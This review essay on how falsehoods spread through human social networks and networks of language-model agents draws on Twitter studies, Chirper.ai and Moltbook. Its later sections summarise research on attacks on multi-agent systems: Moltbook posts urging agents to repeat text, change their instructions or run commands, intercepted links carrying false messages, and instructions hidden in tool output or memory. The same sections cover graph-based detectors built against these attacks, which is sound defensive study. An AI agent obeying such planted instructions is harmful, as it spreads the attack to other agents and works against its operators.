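Two studies of American voters on Twitter found that a tiny minority shared most of the fake news. Both classified sources rather than individual stories, counting links to websites that look like news outlets but lack their editorial standards. *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues, 2019) matched accounts to voter registration records. *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter* (Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg, 2024) repeated the approach for the 2020 election with a much larger sample.

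| | 2016 election | 2020 election |
|---|---|---|
| Voters in the sample | 16,442 | 664,391 |
| Fake news as a share of political links posted | 6.7% | 7.0% |
| Voters who posted about 80% of the fake news | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Fake-news links a day from a typical supersharer | 1.7 | 2.8 |

Both papers call this minority supersharers. The first sample had only about 16 of them, but the second had 2,107, enough to study their position in the network. About 5.2% of the voters followed at least one supersharer. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues measured a person's network influence by adding up the degrees of that person's contacts. On this measure, the median supersharer ranked at the 86th percentile of the sample and scored 29% higher than the median heavy sharer of other political news.

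Supersharers were well placed in the network, but they differed from other voters far more in how much they posted. The average voter in the sample shared 0.01 fake-news links a day, and a supersharer shared hundreds of times as many. Three quarters of supersharers' tweets were retweets, and the researchers found little sign of automation. The data don't show whether supersharers' position caused any of their influence, since people who post constantly may also attract more followers.

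Grinberg and colleagues simulated a cap of 20 political links per person per day. The cap removed 32% of the fake-news content but only 1% of what people other than supersharers had posted.

Their results also complicate the claim that falsehood is more infectious. After excluding the most extreme accounts, they found that people with a link in their feed from a source that matched their politics were about equally likely to share it whether or not the source was fake. Vosoughi and colleagues studied individual fact-checked claims instead of sources, and did not know who had been exposed to them. Fake outlets also publish many stories that few people share, which would lower their average sharing rate. The two results can therefore both be right, but the 70% figure shouldn't be treated as a general property of falsehoods.

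Accounts likely to spread low-credibility content can be identified from their past record, without a map of the network. *Identifying and characterizing superspreaders of low-credibility content on Twitter* compares several ways of identifying them in advance. One of the best was the $h$-index, borrowed from the study of scientific citations. An account has an $h$-index of 10 if ten of its low-credibility posts each received at least ten retweets. Ten accounts originated more than 34% of the low-credibility content in the following eight months.

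### Core position, degree and the limits of forecasting

A person can have many contacts and still be badly placed to spread anything, if those contacts lead nowhere. Kitsak and colleagues (2010), in *Identification of influential spreaders in complex networks*, proposed to capture this with a measure called the $k$-shell, which one finds by stripping a network from the outside in:

1. Remove everyone with a single link. This may leave others with only one link, so remove them as well, and continue until no such person remains. All those removed belong to shell 1.
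2. Do the same with everyone who now has two links or fewer. They form shell 2.
3. Continue with three, four and so on until nobody is left.

For example, a hub might have 20 contacts who know nobody else, plus one link to a member of a group of six people who all know each other. The first step removes the 20 contacts, which leaves the hub with one link, so it is also in shell 1. The group's members have only five or six links each, but they remain until the fifth step. The hub therefore ranks first by degree even though it is in the lowest $k$-shell.

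In real human networks, including email exchanges, hospital patients and friendships on the blogging site LiveJournal, Kitsak and colleagues found that a person's shell predicted the size of an outbreak better than degree or betweenness did. The ranking of people by shell also persisted after half the links were removed at random, which matters because researchers seldom have a complete network. However, the outbreaks were computer simulations of diseases, which spread by simple contagion.

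Later work found two weaknesses. *Core-like groups result in invalidation of identifying super-spreader by k-shell decomposition* (2014) argues that tightly linked groups can make the measure misleading. The six people in the example would still be in shell 5 if their only link to the rest of the network connected them to a million people. In *Absence of Influential Spreaders in Rumor Dynamics*, Borge-Holthoefer and Moreno (2012) replaced the disease model with a rumour model, in which people stop spreading a story once they meet others who already know it. A person's shell then no longer predicted how far a rumour would spread from them. The best measure of position therefore depended on the rule for spreading, even on the same human networks.

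It is hard to forecast how far any one post will spread. *Everyone's an Influencer* (Bakshy, Hofman and colleagues, 2011) examined 74 million cascades that 1.6 million Twitter users started by posting links. The largest cascades tended to come from users with many followers whose earlier posts had also spread. Most posts by such users still spread little or not at all, so degree (here, follower count) and past success predicted the average size of a user's cascades much better than the size of any single one.

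In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) asked whether better data would improve predictions, or whether the system itself is too unpredictable. Even with extensive information on users, content and past performance, their best models explained less than half of the variance in the size of Twitter cascades. They then simulated spreading on a scale-free network similar to Twitter and found that realistic limits on accuracy were not far from what their models had achieved. Some of the remaining variance may therefore be impossible to predict with any graph measure.

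In *Ex ante prediction of cascade sizes on networks of agents*, Ormerod and Evans (2011) reach a similar conclusion from simulations of threshold contagion. They tried to predict each cascade's size from information available before it began. Their regressions explained 32% of the variance on random networks, 40% on small-world networks and 46% on scale-free networks. They interpret the results as support for the idea that large cascades depend more on a mass of easily influenced people than on a few influential ones.

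*Social Contagion* (2012), a study of Twitter and the news-sharing site Digg, notes that when a hub joins a cascade, the cascade becomes much broader but not much deeper. Measuring only depth could therefore make hubs seem unimportant.

### Clustering, thresholds and tipping points

Most of these studies observe existing networks, but Centola built his own for *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment* (2010). He recruited 1,528 people to an online health community and gave each a fixed set of anonymous "health buddies". Some groups had clustered networks, and others had randomly rewired networks with the same number of buddies per person. When someone registered for a health forum, their buddies received an email about it.

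On average, about 54% of people in the clustered networks joined the forum, compared with 38% in the random ones, and the behaviour spread about four times as fast. People were more likely to join if they received a second email about another buddy. These results strongly support clustering as a predictor, because degree was the same in both conditions. The random networks had shorter paths, so the behaviour would have spread better in them if distance had mattered most.

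On Digg, clustering seems to have had the opposite effect. *Social Contagion* reports that sharing there departed from standard models of simple contagion in a way that severely limited cascade size. In an earlier paper on Digg, *What Stops Social Epidemics?* (2011), Ver Steeg, Ghosh and Lerman explain that further exposures did little to persuade people who had already ignored a story. The repeat exposures that clustering produces were therefore largely wasted.

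The two results may differ because voting for a story takes one click, while joining a forum takes some effort and is more useful if others join too. *Do Diffusion Protocols Govern Cascade Growth?* (2018) examines how the requirements for taking part affected 98 of the largest cascades on Facebook. Some required only tapping a button to share an image, while the Ice Bucket Challenge required people to post a video of themselves and nominate others to do the same. Requiring more effort slowed a cascade, but people were more likely to take part when staying out would hurt them socially. If the same holds for falsehoods, a shocking headline may spread more like a Digg story, and a conspiracy theory that someone has to defend in public may spread more like membership in Centola's forum.

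The effect of a person's own degree also varies between platforms. In *Local Cascades Induced Global Contagion*, Karsai, Iñiguez and colleagues (2016) measured the fraction of a Skype user's contacts who had adopted a service before that user did. These fractions had about the same distribution for people with few and with many contacts, as a fractional threshold would predict. On Twitter, Hodas and Lerman (2012) found in *How Visibility and Divided Attention Constrain Social Contagion* that users who followed many accounts were less likely to retweet any particular message. New posts quickly push older ones down a busy feed, so these users may never see the message. A hub can therefore have a large audience and still be unlikely to pass on a given claim from someone else.

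These thresholds describe individuals. In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues looked for the threshold of a whole group, called the critical fraction. They put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members played in pairs and earned money if both chose the same name for a picture. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers introduced confederates who always used a different one. When confederates made up at least about 25% of the group, most or all of the others switched to the new name, while smaller minorities converted few people.

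The 25% figure is easy to overgeneralize because it comes from small groups that were agreeing on an arbitrary name. Participants lost money whenever they failed to match, so switching became profitable once enough partners used the new name. As in the agents' naming game, nobody had a factual reason to resist the new name. The researchers' model also predicts that the critical fraction depends on how many past rounds people consider. Any two members of a group could meet, and the experiment did not vary the network's shape, so it does not show that any graph measure predicts spread better than another.

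A more recent experiment did vary the arrangement of a minority. In *Enhancing the Cohesion and Influence of Minority Opinions Through Clustering* (2025), 456 students in online networks in China answered questions such as whether people buy Huawei products mainly for their quality. According to the paper, clustering makes a minority's opinions more cohesive and influential. That agrees with Centola's forum experiment, though it again concerns opinions with no correct answer.

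### Influence or similarity?

Friends tend to resemble each other, which sociologists call homophily. This resemblance can make people appear to influence their friends when they do not.

Suppose half of the people in a network are keen on politics and share a certain story with probability 0.4, while the other half share it with probability 0.1. Each person decides alone, and 80% of friendships join people of the same kind. Someone whose friend shared the story is then more likely to be keen on politics, so they share it with probability 0.304, compared with 0.232 for someone whose friend did not. This difference of about 7 percentage points arises only because friends tend to have similar interests, but it looks like contagion. It disappears if we compare only people who are equally keen.

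Researchers can rarely measure everything that friends have in common, so this problem affects most observational studies of networks. *Evidence for complex contagion models of social contagion from observational data* describes the controversy over the finding that people are more likely to become obese after a friend does. It also describes how Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan (2009) tried to set an upper limit on influence. They studied how a mobile app spread among 27 million users of an instant-messaging network, and matched people whose friends had adopted the app with similar people whose friends had not. Homophily could account for at least half of the adoptions that looked like contagion. Methods without such matching overestimated influence severalfold.

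Random assignment avoids the problem, because it gives people with similar friends different treatments. Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012), in *A 61-Million-Person Experiment in Social Influence and Political Mobilization*, used it on the day of the 2010 US congressional elections. Facebook showed about 60 million users a message encouraging them to vote, with pictures of friends who had clicked an "I Voted" button. About 600,000 other users saw the message without the pictures, and a similar number saw no message.

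The researchers checked a sample of these users against public voting records. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw the message with their friends' pictures than among people who saw no message. The message without pictures had no measurable effect on turnout, so the pictures of friends seem to have caused the increase. The researchers estimate the message produced about 60,000 extra votes directly and another 280,000 through the friends of people who saw it.

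Almost all of this indirect effect came from close friends, whom the researchers identified by how often the two people interacted on Facebook. Ordinary degree counts every friend equally, so it would have predicted poorly who could persuade whom. Weighting links by the strength of the relationship fits these results better.

*Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) reports a repeat of the experiment during the 2012 presidential election, when campaigns were already urging most people to vote. A similar message again raised turnout among the people who received it, and it also raised turnout among their close friends. Most people already approve of voting, though, so neither experiment shows that friends can persuade each other of something false.

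Homophily may also matter more in the later stages of a cascade. Liang (2021), in *Decreasing social contagion effects in diffusion cascades*, examined retweets at different depths and compared users by whom they followed. At greater depths, contacts had less influence and similarity between users mattered more. Long chains of retweets may therefore be weaker evidence of persuasion than they appear, because much of the sharing may come from like-minded people who would have shared the story anyway.

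## Do agent networks behave like human ones?

Some researchers instruct language-model agents to answer as particular people, so that a simulated population can replace a human one. Others study agents as participants in their own right, which debate questions or post on forums. These uses raise different questions. Agents could imitate people badly and still form networks in which falsehoods spread by the same rules as in human networks. They could also match the averages of a human survey but respond to one another quite differently from people.

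### Agents as stand-ins for people

*Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (Choi, Young and Ferrara, 2026) tested whether models can reproduce people's answers about misinformation. It used three surveys that asked people whether they believed and would share false claims, such as the claim that vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals.

| Survey | Country and year | Respondents | False claims |
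|---|---|---|---|
| Public health | United States, 2023 | 486 | 5 |
| Climate change | United States, 2025 | 377 | 3 |
| Pandemic politics | South Korea, 2020 | 708 | 5 |

Respondents had also listed people they talk to and reported how well these contacts knew one another. The researchers turned each respondent's answers into a profile covering personal network, demographics, attitudes and habits. They then asked six models to answer as that person: GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, DeepSeek-V3, Grok 4.1 Fast and Olmo 3.1 32B. Some models ran in several modes, which gave thirteen answers per question. The main analysis averages these answers.

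The next table compares people with the simulated respondents. Explained variance is the share of the differences between respondents that a regression on the profiles can predict.

| Survey | Belief–sharing correlation, people | Simulated | Explained variance in belief, people | Simulated | Explained variance in sharing, people | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public health | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.86 |
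| Climate change | 0.42 | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.21 | 0.75 |
| Pandemic politics | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.04 | 0.58 |

Simulated respondents shared what they believed far more consistently than people did, and their profiles predicted their answers far better than people's profiles did. Part of the gap in prediction comes from the method, because averaging thirteen simulated answers removes random variation that remains in a single human answer.

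Choi and colleagues tested how much the personal network mattered by removing the network features from the regression and measuring the loss in predictive power. In the human data, network features and attitudes both contributed substantially to predictive power in all three surveys. In the simulated data, removing the network features reduced it little or not at all, and attitudes accounted for most of it. Averaging can't easily explain this result, because it affects the regressions with and without network features alike. Moving the network information from the start of the profile to the end, or replacing it with summary figures, made little difference.

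Two of these features are close to graph measures. The number of contacts is a person's degree, and the density among the contacts is that person's clustering coefficient. The others describe traits of the contacts, such as their average age or political leaning. Choi and colleagues removed all these features together, so the test doesn't show whether the structure of a personal network or the traits of its members matter more. The human regressions explain only 4% to 23% of the variance, so even an important group of features accounts for little of it.

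These results count against using such personas to study how rumours spread through human society. A simulation would understate the influence of people's social surroundings and miss people who share a claim without believing it. But the simulated respondents only read a description of their contacts and never received a message from them, so the study doesn't show that agents ignore their neighbours. In *NetSafe* and many other experiments, agents clearly respond to them.

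### The comparison, point by point

The next table sets the agent experiments beside the human studies.

| Point | People | Agents | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having many contacts | Skype users adopted at about the same fraction of adopters whatever their degree; Twitter users who followed more accounts were less likely to retweet any one message | Agents with more contacts need more sharers, but a smaller fraction | Mixed |
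| Hubs as sources | Posts from accounts with many followers spread further on average | An attacker needs far fewer sources on hubs | Agrees in direction |
| Clustering | Helped a health forum gain members, but seems to have limited sharing on Digg | Helped neighbours agree on a convention | Missing for falsehoods |
| Critical fraction | About 25% in small groups | 0.2% to 43.5% (medians), depending on the model and the word | Conflicts |
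| Pull of false content | False stories were 70% more likely to be retweeted in one study, but links to fake and real outlets were shared about equally in another | Truth spread better than falsehood in some debates | Seems to conflict |
| Pull of novel content | False rumours were more novel | No experiment varied novelty | Missing |

The results on having many contacts resemble those of the Twitter study, but the mechanism differs. People can miss messages in a busy feed, whereas Baumann and Starnini told each agent in its prompt how many of its contacts had shared the post. The agents also required a smaller fraction of their contacts to have shared the post, which conflicts with the Skype data.

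The evidence from agent and human networks agrees most closely on hubs. Much of the hubs' advantage seems to come from message volume, both in the agents' naming game and among Twitter's supersharers.

The agent figures for the critical fraction are medians from Passaro and colleagues' complete networks with randomly placed sources. The human value lies within their range, but the range is so wide that almost any plausible value would. People in Centola's experiment had little reason to prefer one name, whereas models often begin with a strong preference for one word, so an average over models would mean little. Network shape is a further complication, which the human experiment left out. Hashemi and Macy observe in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) that the agent study *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello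 and Baronchelli, 2025) also relied on random interactions.

The apparent conflict over false content may come from the difference in tasks. Agents in the debates had to find a correct answer, while Twitter users were choosing what to share. An agent told to maximise engagement might behave more like the Twitter users. But agents might differ from people even on the same task. According to Hashemi and Macy, an earlier simulation of opinion dynamics by Chuang and colleagues showed a strong inherent bias toward accurate information. Such a bias would make agents poor substitutes for misinformed people, and it would protect agents from misinformation only on subjects where the model is already accurate.

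### Chirper.ai, a network that agents built

In most of these studies, experimenters chose the links between agents, but on Chirper.ai, a platform resembling X, the agents choose whom to follow. Each agent has a memory and usually a backstory, an initial description of its personality. The platform repeatedly prompts it to pick an action, such as posting, replying or following. According to Hashemi and Macy, people don't interfere further. They studied 7 million English posts made by 32,000 agents between April 2023 and May 2024.

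The network resembles human ones in several ways. Most agents have few links and a few have very many, and 42.8% of follow links are mutual, which is similar to the share on human platforms. Clustering is lower than on Facebook and about the same as on Twitter. The clearest oddity is a surplus of agents with 10 to 25 links, for which Hashemi and Macy found no technical explanation. They suspect that agents follow others differently than people do.

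They also conclude that the network is not a small world, which is doubtful. A small world is usually defined as a network with paths about as short as in a random network and clustering well above random. The average shortest path here is 3.00 links, compared with 2.95 in a random network with the same degrees. The network of mutual follows has 23,616 agents and 223,713 links, or about 19 links per agent. Placing those links purely at random would give clustering of only about 0.0008. Unequal degrees would raise that baseline, but clustering in the range found on Twitter is probably still well above it.

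When agents followed an account, its posts were already 1.91 times as similar to their own as those of accounts they did not follow. The similarity between connected agents then rose about sixfold over a year, which Hashemi and Macy interpret as evidence of social influence. But this comparison includes only connected agents, and the whole population may have drifted toward one style. The posts also became easier for a detector of machine-written text to recognise over time, which fits such a drift.

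Attempts to predict agents' views give better evidence of some link between neighbours. A classifier given only agents' backstories predicted whether an agent was positive or negative about humans with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 80.1. Adding the neighbours' posts and opinions raised the score to 83.3. For political leaning, it rose from 64.2 to 69.2. The neighbours' posts and opinions therefore contain information that the backstories lack, although this could reflect agents choosing like-minded contacts as well as neighbours influencing each other.

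The study has no data on the spread of falsehoods, but it covers harmful content. About 31% of agents posted something toxic at least once. These agents were less segregated from the rest than toxic users are in human networks. The assortativity coefficient, which is 0 when agents link regardless of toxicity and 1 when toxic agents link only to toxic agents and non-toxic agents only to non-toxic ones, was 0.064, compared with 0.125 and 0.150 in two human datasets.

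Hashemi and Macy also traced two hashtags back to the first agent that used each one.

| Hashtag | Agents who used it | Followers of the first user | Accounts the first user followed | First user's closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| #AIRights | 1,833 | 71 | 74 | 0.398 |
| #KillAllHumans | 91 | 9 | 12 | 0.343 |

They suggest that #AIRights spread widely because it started at a central agent. The comparison agrees with the experiments on hubs, but the two hashtags differed in content as well as starting position. Safety training could make models avoid #KillAllHumans wherever it starts. The agent that started #AIRights also wasn't a large hub. It had less than twice the average of about 38 links, and its closeness was 0.9 standard deviations above the mean. That seems a small advantage to explain a twentyfold difference in reach. The agent's popularity could also be partly a result of the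 hashtag's success.

### The shape of Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum modelled on Reddit, opened in January 2026 and allows only agents to post and vote. Its early network looks less like a conversation than Chirper's does. In *Let There Be Claws*, Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) collected 20,040 posts and 192,410 comments from the forum's first twelve days and drew a link whenever one account commented on another's post. Only 1% of links were reciprocated. The top 1% of accounts received 97% of the upvotes.

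There was also no overlap between the 20 accounts that commented most and the 20 that attracted the most comments from active commenters. One account commented on posts by 3,473 others, while the most widely noticed account received comments from 423. Heavy commenters see many authors' claims but may have few readers, and popular authors may read little. If this separation is real, a falsehood from a popular author could reach many agents at once and then stop, because those agents have few readers of their own. In a human network, a hub that both reads others and has readers can keep a falsehood spreading.

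Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, counted replies as well as comments on posts and also found a sparse network with prominent hubs, low reciprocity and clustered neighbourhoods. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) reports more clustering than the agents' degrees alone would produce, and hubs that interact mainly with poorly connected agents. By contrast, in human networks with high clustering, well-connected people usually have a weak tendency to link to one another. Hubs surrounded by poorly connected agents resemble a set of star networks, the arrangement that gave a persistent source the most influence in the anchored averaging model.

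The exact measurements are less certain than the general picture. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, reports a reciprocity of 0.197 for the first three and a half days, about twenty times the value that Price and colleagues found. Incomplete data may explain much of the difference. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) counts 290,251 posts and 1.84 million comments up to the date when Price and colleagues' data ends, so they had about 7% of the posts and a tenth of the comments. If a sample keeps each link with probability 0.1, it includes the reverse of a sampled link only 10% of the time, so a true reciprocity of 20% would appear as 2%. Price and colleagues also left out replies within threads, and they describe their reciprocity figure as a lower bound.

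*Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) reports a mean degree of 4.164, a diameter of 9, a mean distance of 3.44 and clustering of 0.109. It infers from the short distances that information can spread rapidly. But density is the mean degree divided by $N-1$ for a network of $N$ agents, so the reported density of 0.011 implies only about 380 agents, while the platform had thousands of active accounts within days of launching. Short paths also show only how quickly a claim could travel if agents repeated it, and Holtz found that 93.5% of comments on Moltbook received no reply.

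Hubs may not last either. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* finds no persistent supernodes in the daily networks, so an agent that looks central over two weeks may have been central for only part of that time.

### Does anything spread from agent to agent there?

The most direct test so far found almost no spread. *Mind Viruses* (2026) searched Moltbook posts up to 18 March for text that urged agents to repeat it, change their own instructions or run commands. The search covered about 700,000 posts, excluding a large spam campaign. Keywords picked out roughly 35,000 candidates, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged which were real attempts to spread. In each case, one or a few agents wrote most or all of the posts, and new posts soon ceased after those agents stopped.

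The most prominent example advertised a community on the site and contained a block of text designed to be copied into replies or new posts. In terms of the Twitter cascade model, each repost led on average to far fewer than one further repost, so the message would have died out unless a source kept posting it. Grinberg and colleagues' supersharers were also a few accounts that produced most of the content, although their human followers did pass some of it on.

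*Mind Viruses* describes this analysis as rough. It searched for explicit instructions to spread a message, which agents might recognise as attacks while still repeating an ordinary factual error. The search would also miss an agent that accepted a claim and used it elsewhere without reposting it.

Even a large amount of repeated text isn't enough to show contagion, because an account can post text its operator supplied without having read it on the site. Holtz found that 34.1% of messages were exact duplicates of viral templates. Price and colleagues found one title 413 times, which they consider consistent with a coordinated campaign. They also found many standard commands for creating crypto tokens.

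*Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (2026) sets out a more formal test. It orders posts that share a phrase by time, then checks whether each further exposure raises an agent's chance of using the phrase by the same amount (simple contagion), by more (complex contagion) or by less (saturating contagion). The test counts even a two-word phrase used by two agents as a cascade. Agents running the same model often use the same phrases without influencing each other, so some of these cascades could reflect shared vocabulary rather than contagion.

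It is also unclear who controlled the accounts. Price and colleagues cite a security flaw, reported by Reuters, that implied weak or absent checks on whether a person or an agent operated an account. They conclude that agents can't be distinguished from people or simple scripts using public data. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) finds that popularity and attention follow many of the same statistical patterns as on human sites, but it also warns that nobody can fully verify the agents' autonomy. For example, fourteen accounts promoting the cryptocurrency Nano posted in the same few communities and formed an almost complete network. A graph measure would show a tight cluster of accounts reinforcing one another, but one person could have been running them all.

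### Copies of one model are not independent witnesses

Human contacts aren't fully independent sources, since ten people who repeat a claim may have learned it from one newspaper. Copies of one model are less independent, because they had the same training and tend to make the same mistakes even if they never communicate.

Suppose an agent considers a claim equally likely to be true or false, and each contact judges such claims correctly 80% of the time. If one contact endorses the claim, the probability that it is true rises to 0.80. If three independent contacts endorse it, the probability is

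$$\frac{0.8^3}{0.8^3+0.2^3}\approx 0.985.$$

If the three contacts are copies that always give the same answer, the probability stays at 0.80. If they give a shared answer half the time and judge independently otherwise, the probability rises to about 0.86. An agent that counts each contact as separate evidence will therefore be too confident.

For $n$ contacts whose errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the equivalent number of independent contacts is

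$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

Five contacts with a correlation of 0.5 provide only as much evidence as 1.7 independent ones. At that correlation, the number can never exceed 2, however many contacts the agent gains. Degree then counts messages accurately but greatly overstates how much evidence they contain.

Choi and colleagues' results show that different models can share errors too. For belief in the climate claims, the thirteen sets of simulated answers had a mean correlation of 0.25 with people's real answers. If the errors had been independent, averaging the sets would have largely cancelled them and raised the correlation to about 0.68, but the correlation for the average was only 0.29. Some shared error was unavoidable, because every model read the same profile and no profile fully determines what someone believes. Agents that all receive the same misleading document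 are in much the same position.

Shared errors should make some outcomes less dependent on the network. Agents that share a model should all resist a falsehood that contradicts something the model has learned well, and offer little resistance to a plausible one. Links should matter most for claims in between. Using several models may help, but Laustsen and colleagues' results suggest it won't always, since Llama 3.3 70B was more susceptible to other models than to its own copies.

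### Assigned links and chosen links

In most agent experiments, the researcher decides who reads whom. People and agents on social platforms mostly choose their contacts, so their links also reflect their interests and popularity.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *Homophily-Induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-Based Multi-Agent AI Systems*, studied how agents choose their connections. They grew networks from 4 members to 1,500. Each newcomer saw 10 or 50 randomly selected members and chose two, three or five to connect to. It knew how many connections each one had and, in some runs, one attribute such as age or political orientation. Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o Mini, Llama 4 Scout and Claude 3 Haiku all favoured members who already had many connections. When the prompt included attributes, they also favoured similar members. Politics and religion divided the networks most, while age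 and gender had a more gradual effect.

Both preferences could change how a falsehood spreads. Favouring popular members creates hubs and gives early arrivals an advantage. On Moltbook, the earliest quarter of posting accounts averaged 1,692 upvotes and the latest quarter 1.9, although the early accounts had more time to collect them. Favouring similar members creates the same homophily problem as in human networks, so clustering could predict where a falsehood appears even if it rarely spread through the links.

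The experiment covered only how links form, and its newcomers had little information besides popularity and a label. Chirper's agents had whole posts to read, and their political sorting was less clear. Assortativity by political leaning was 0.13, compared with 0.58 in a human network, but another measure of polarization was higher than in human networks.

Human studies can also assign links, as Centola did in his forum experiment. The closest agent equivalent would vary clustering in the same way and plant a falsehood. Moltbook and *NetSafe* differ both in how their links formed and in who or what those links connect, as do *NetSafe* and Twitter.

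## How can the predictions be tested and used when links change?

A system's design specifies which agents are allowed to write to one another, but a falsehood spreads only through messages that agents read. An agent might never use a permitted link, or might use it only after the group has settled on an answer. Links can also be added or removed during a task, for example when agents choose their own contacts. In these cases, measures computed from the design can describe a different network from the one the agents used.

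Even an accurate map of the used links may predict little. In *MESA*, Li, Domico and colleagues (2026) counted a link only if an agent read its message before the final outcome. They intercepted one link at a time, replaced its messages with plausible false ones, and recorded whether a previously correct outcome became wrong. In their main task, agents with different records and powers handled customers' requests for refunds, exchanges and repairs. The next table gives the percentage of successful attacks that entered through the top-ranked links. The rankings did not use attack results.

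| Ranking of links | Top 10% of links | Top 20% of links |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 15.5 | 22.0 |
| Graph measures | 16.9 | 24.9 |
| Graph measures and test runs | 33.9 | 42.9 |

(Random choice covers more than 10% and 20% because the networks are small and the number of selected links rounds up.)

The graph measures, which included link betweenness and the degrees of the agents at both ends, hardly beat random choice. Adding test runs helped much more. In these runs, Li and colleagues removed a link, or replaced its messages with filler, and measured how far accuracy fell on ordinary tasks. The drop shows how much the agents rely on the link, which can't be determined from its position. But in a software task where every agent had the full specification, the ranking with test runs beat random choice by only 1.2 points.

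### Weighted and time-ordered networks

A weighted network records how much each link carries. If $w_{ij}$ is the number of messages from agent $i$ that agent $j$ reads, the share of $j$'s reading that comes from $i$ is

$$s_{ij}=\frac{w_{ij}}{\sum_l w_{lj}}.$$

An agent that reads eight messages from one contact and one from each of two others has an in-degree of 3, but 80% of the messages it reads come from a single contact. Each contact's share of the messages could replace the equal weights in the averaging models.

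A time-ordered network records every message as a separate, timestamped link. A claim can then travel only along paths where each agent receives it before passing it on. *LoReTTA* (2025), a paper on attacks on changing graphs, calls such a path a temporal or time-respecting walk and requires that its times never decrease. If all agents write simultaneously in each round, the times must strictly increase, because an agent can't relay a message it hasn't yet read.

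Suppose agents A, B and C form a chain. B and C exchange messages in round 1, then A and B in round 2. If A starts with a falsehood, B hears it in round 2, after its only exchange with C, so C never hears it. If C starts with the falsehood, B hears it in round 1 and can pass it to A in round 2. The static graph has a two-link path between A and C in both directions, and its efficiency is 0.833. Efficiency falls to 0.75 when we count only time-respecting paths and average over both directions.

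The order of turns also changes how quickly a claim can travel a given distance. Yu and colleagues' agents all answer at once, so a claim moves at most one link per round. In *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), agents take turns within a round, and each answers after the agents it reads. A claim from the first agent in a one-way chain of six could then reach the last in one round instead of five. *GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2025) models a collaboration as a graph that changes in discrete time steps. If each step covered a whole round, this kind of model would not record the order of turns within the round.

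### Shared boards as hidden hubs

Agents can influence one another without messaging each other directly. If one agent writes to a shared memory, file or notice board and another reads it later, the network diagram may show no link between them.

Suppose a diagram shows six agents linked in a chain, but all six can also read and post to a shared board. If we treat each post as a direct message to every reader, the network is complete. Its diameter is 1 instead of 5, and its efficiency is 1 instead of 0.580. Alternatively, we can treat the board as a seventh node, a hub linked to all six agents.

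The version with a seventh node is usually more useful because it separates writing from reading. A post may wait for days before anyone reads it, so a claim can pass between agents that were never active at the same time. New readers can also still find the claim after its author has changed its answer, so the board acts like a persistent source. But an agent that last read the board before the post appeared hasn't seen the claim. An operator therefore needs a log of reads as well as writes to trace a falsehood.

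### Detectors that learn from the messages

Some defences combine the network with the text of the messages. They look for compromised agents while a conversation is under way, so they detect spread rather than forecast it from the network's shape. *G-Safeguard*, presented at the ACL conference on computational linguistics in 2025, works in four steps:

1. After each round, a text-embedding model converts each agent's answers, and the messages on each link, into lists of numbers.
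2. A graph neural network updates each agent's numbers using those of the agents it reads and of the links between them. Repeating this step brings in information from further away.
3. The model gives each agent a probability of being compromised.
4. The system cuts all outgoing links of the flagged agents before the next round.

Wang and colleagues trained the model on conversations among GPT-4o-mini agents in which the researchers knew which agents were attackers. The networks ranged in density from 0.2 to 1. For attacks through the agents' instructions, the researchers combined these networks with commonsense, general-knowledge and mathematics questions and sampled 800 cases for training.

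The next table shows how the defence performed on commonsense questions when the agents ran on DeepSeek-V3, a model absent from the training data. It gives the percentage of agents that answered wrongly or maliciously.

| Network | Before any exchange | After three rounds, no defence | After three rounds, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 24 | 55 | 31 |
| Tree | 25 | 63 | 29 |
| Star | 25 | 74 | 29 |
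| Random | 24 | 76 | 32 |

The result depended strongly on the network's shape without the defence, but with it all four networks ended only 4 to 8 points above their starting level.

The model also worked on larger networks when Wang and colleagues trained it on groups of eight agents and applied it to groups of 20 to 80 without retraining. After three rounds, it had cut the share of misled agents from 26% to 0% in the group of 20, from 51% to 12% in the group of 65, and from 23% to 2% in the group of 80. *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity* (2026) adapts the same model, *G-Safeguard*, to a less familiar kind of network, a recommendation system with separate agents for users and items. It replaces one component because users and items have very different degrees. The adapted defence delayed the contamination and lowered the level at which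 it stopped growing.

New attacks seem to be harder for the model than new networks. In *BlindGuard*, Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained *G-Safeguard* on attacks through instructions and tested it on attacks through agents' memories. The chance that it scored a compromised agent higher than an ordinary one was 60% to 64% across four network shapes, compared with 94% to 96% in their main test of the same kind of attack. Random guessing would give 50%. The researchers were promoting a rival method, which scored 73% to 79%, but the size of the fall suggests that *G-Safeguard* had partly learned what one kind of attack looks like.

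The defence can also increase the number of misbehaving agents. It did so in all four network shapes for groups running Claude 3.5 Haiku when attackers passed on malicious instructions hidden in tool output. In the star, 25% of agents ended up misbehaving with the defence, compared with 17% without it.

Wang and colleagues report no tests on networks without an attacker, so they don't show how often the model would cut off honest agents. In their tests, Miao and colleagues always flagged three agents, which was the true number of attackers. The same rule would isolate three honest agents in a network without attackers. The network could then lose information that only one of those agents held.

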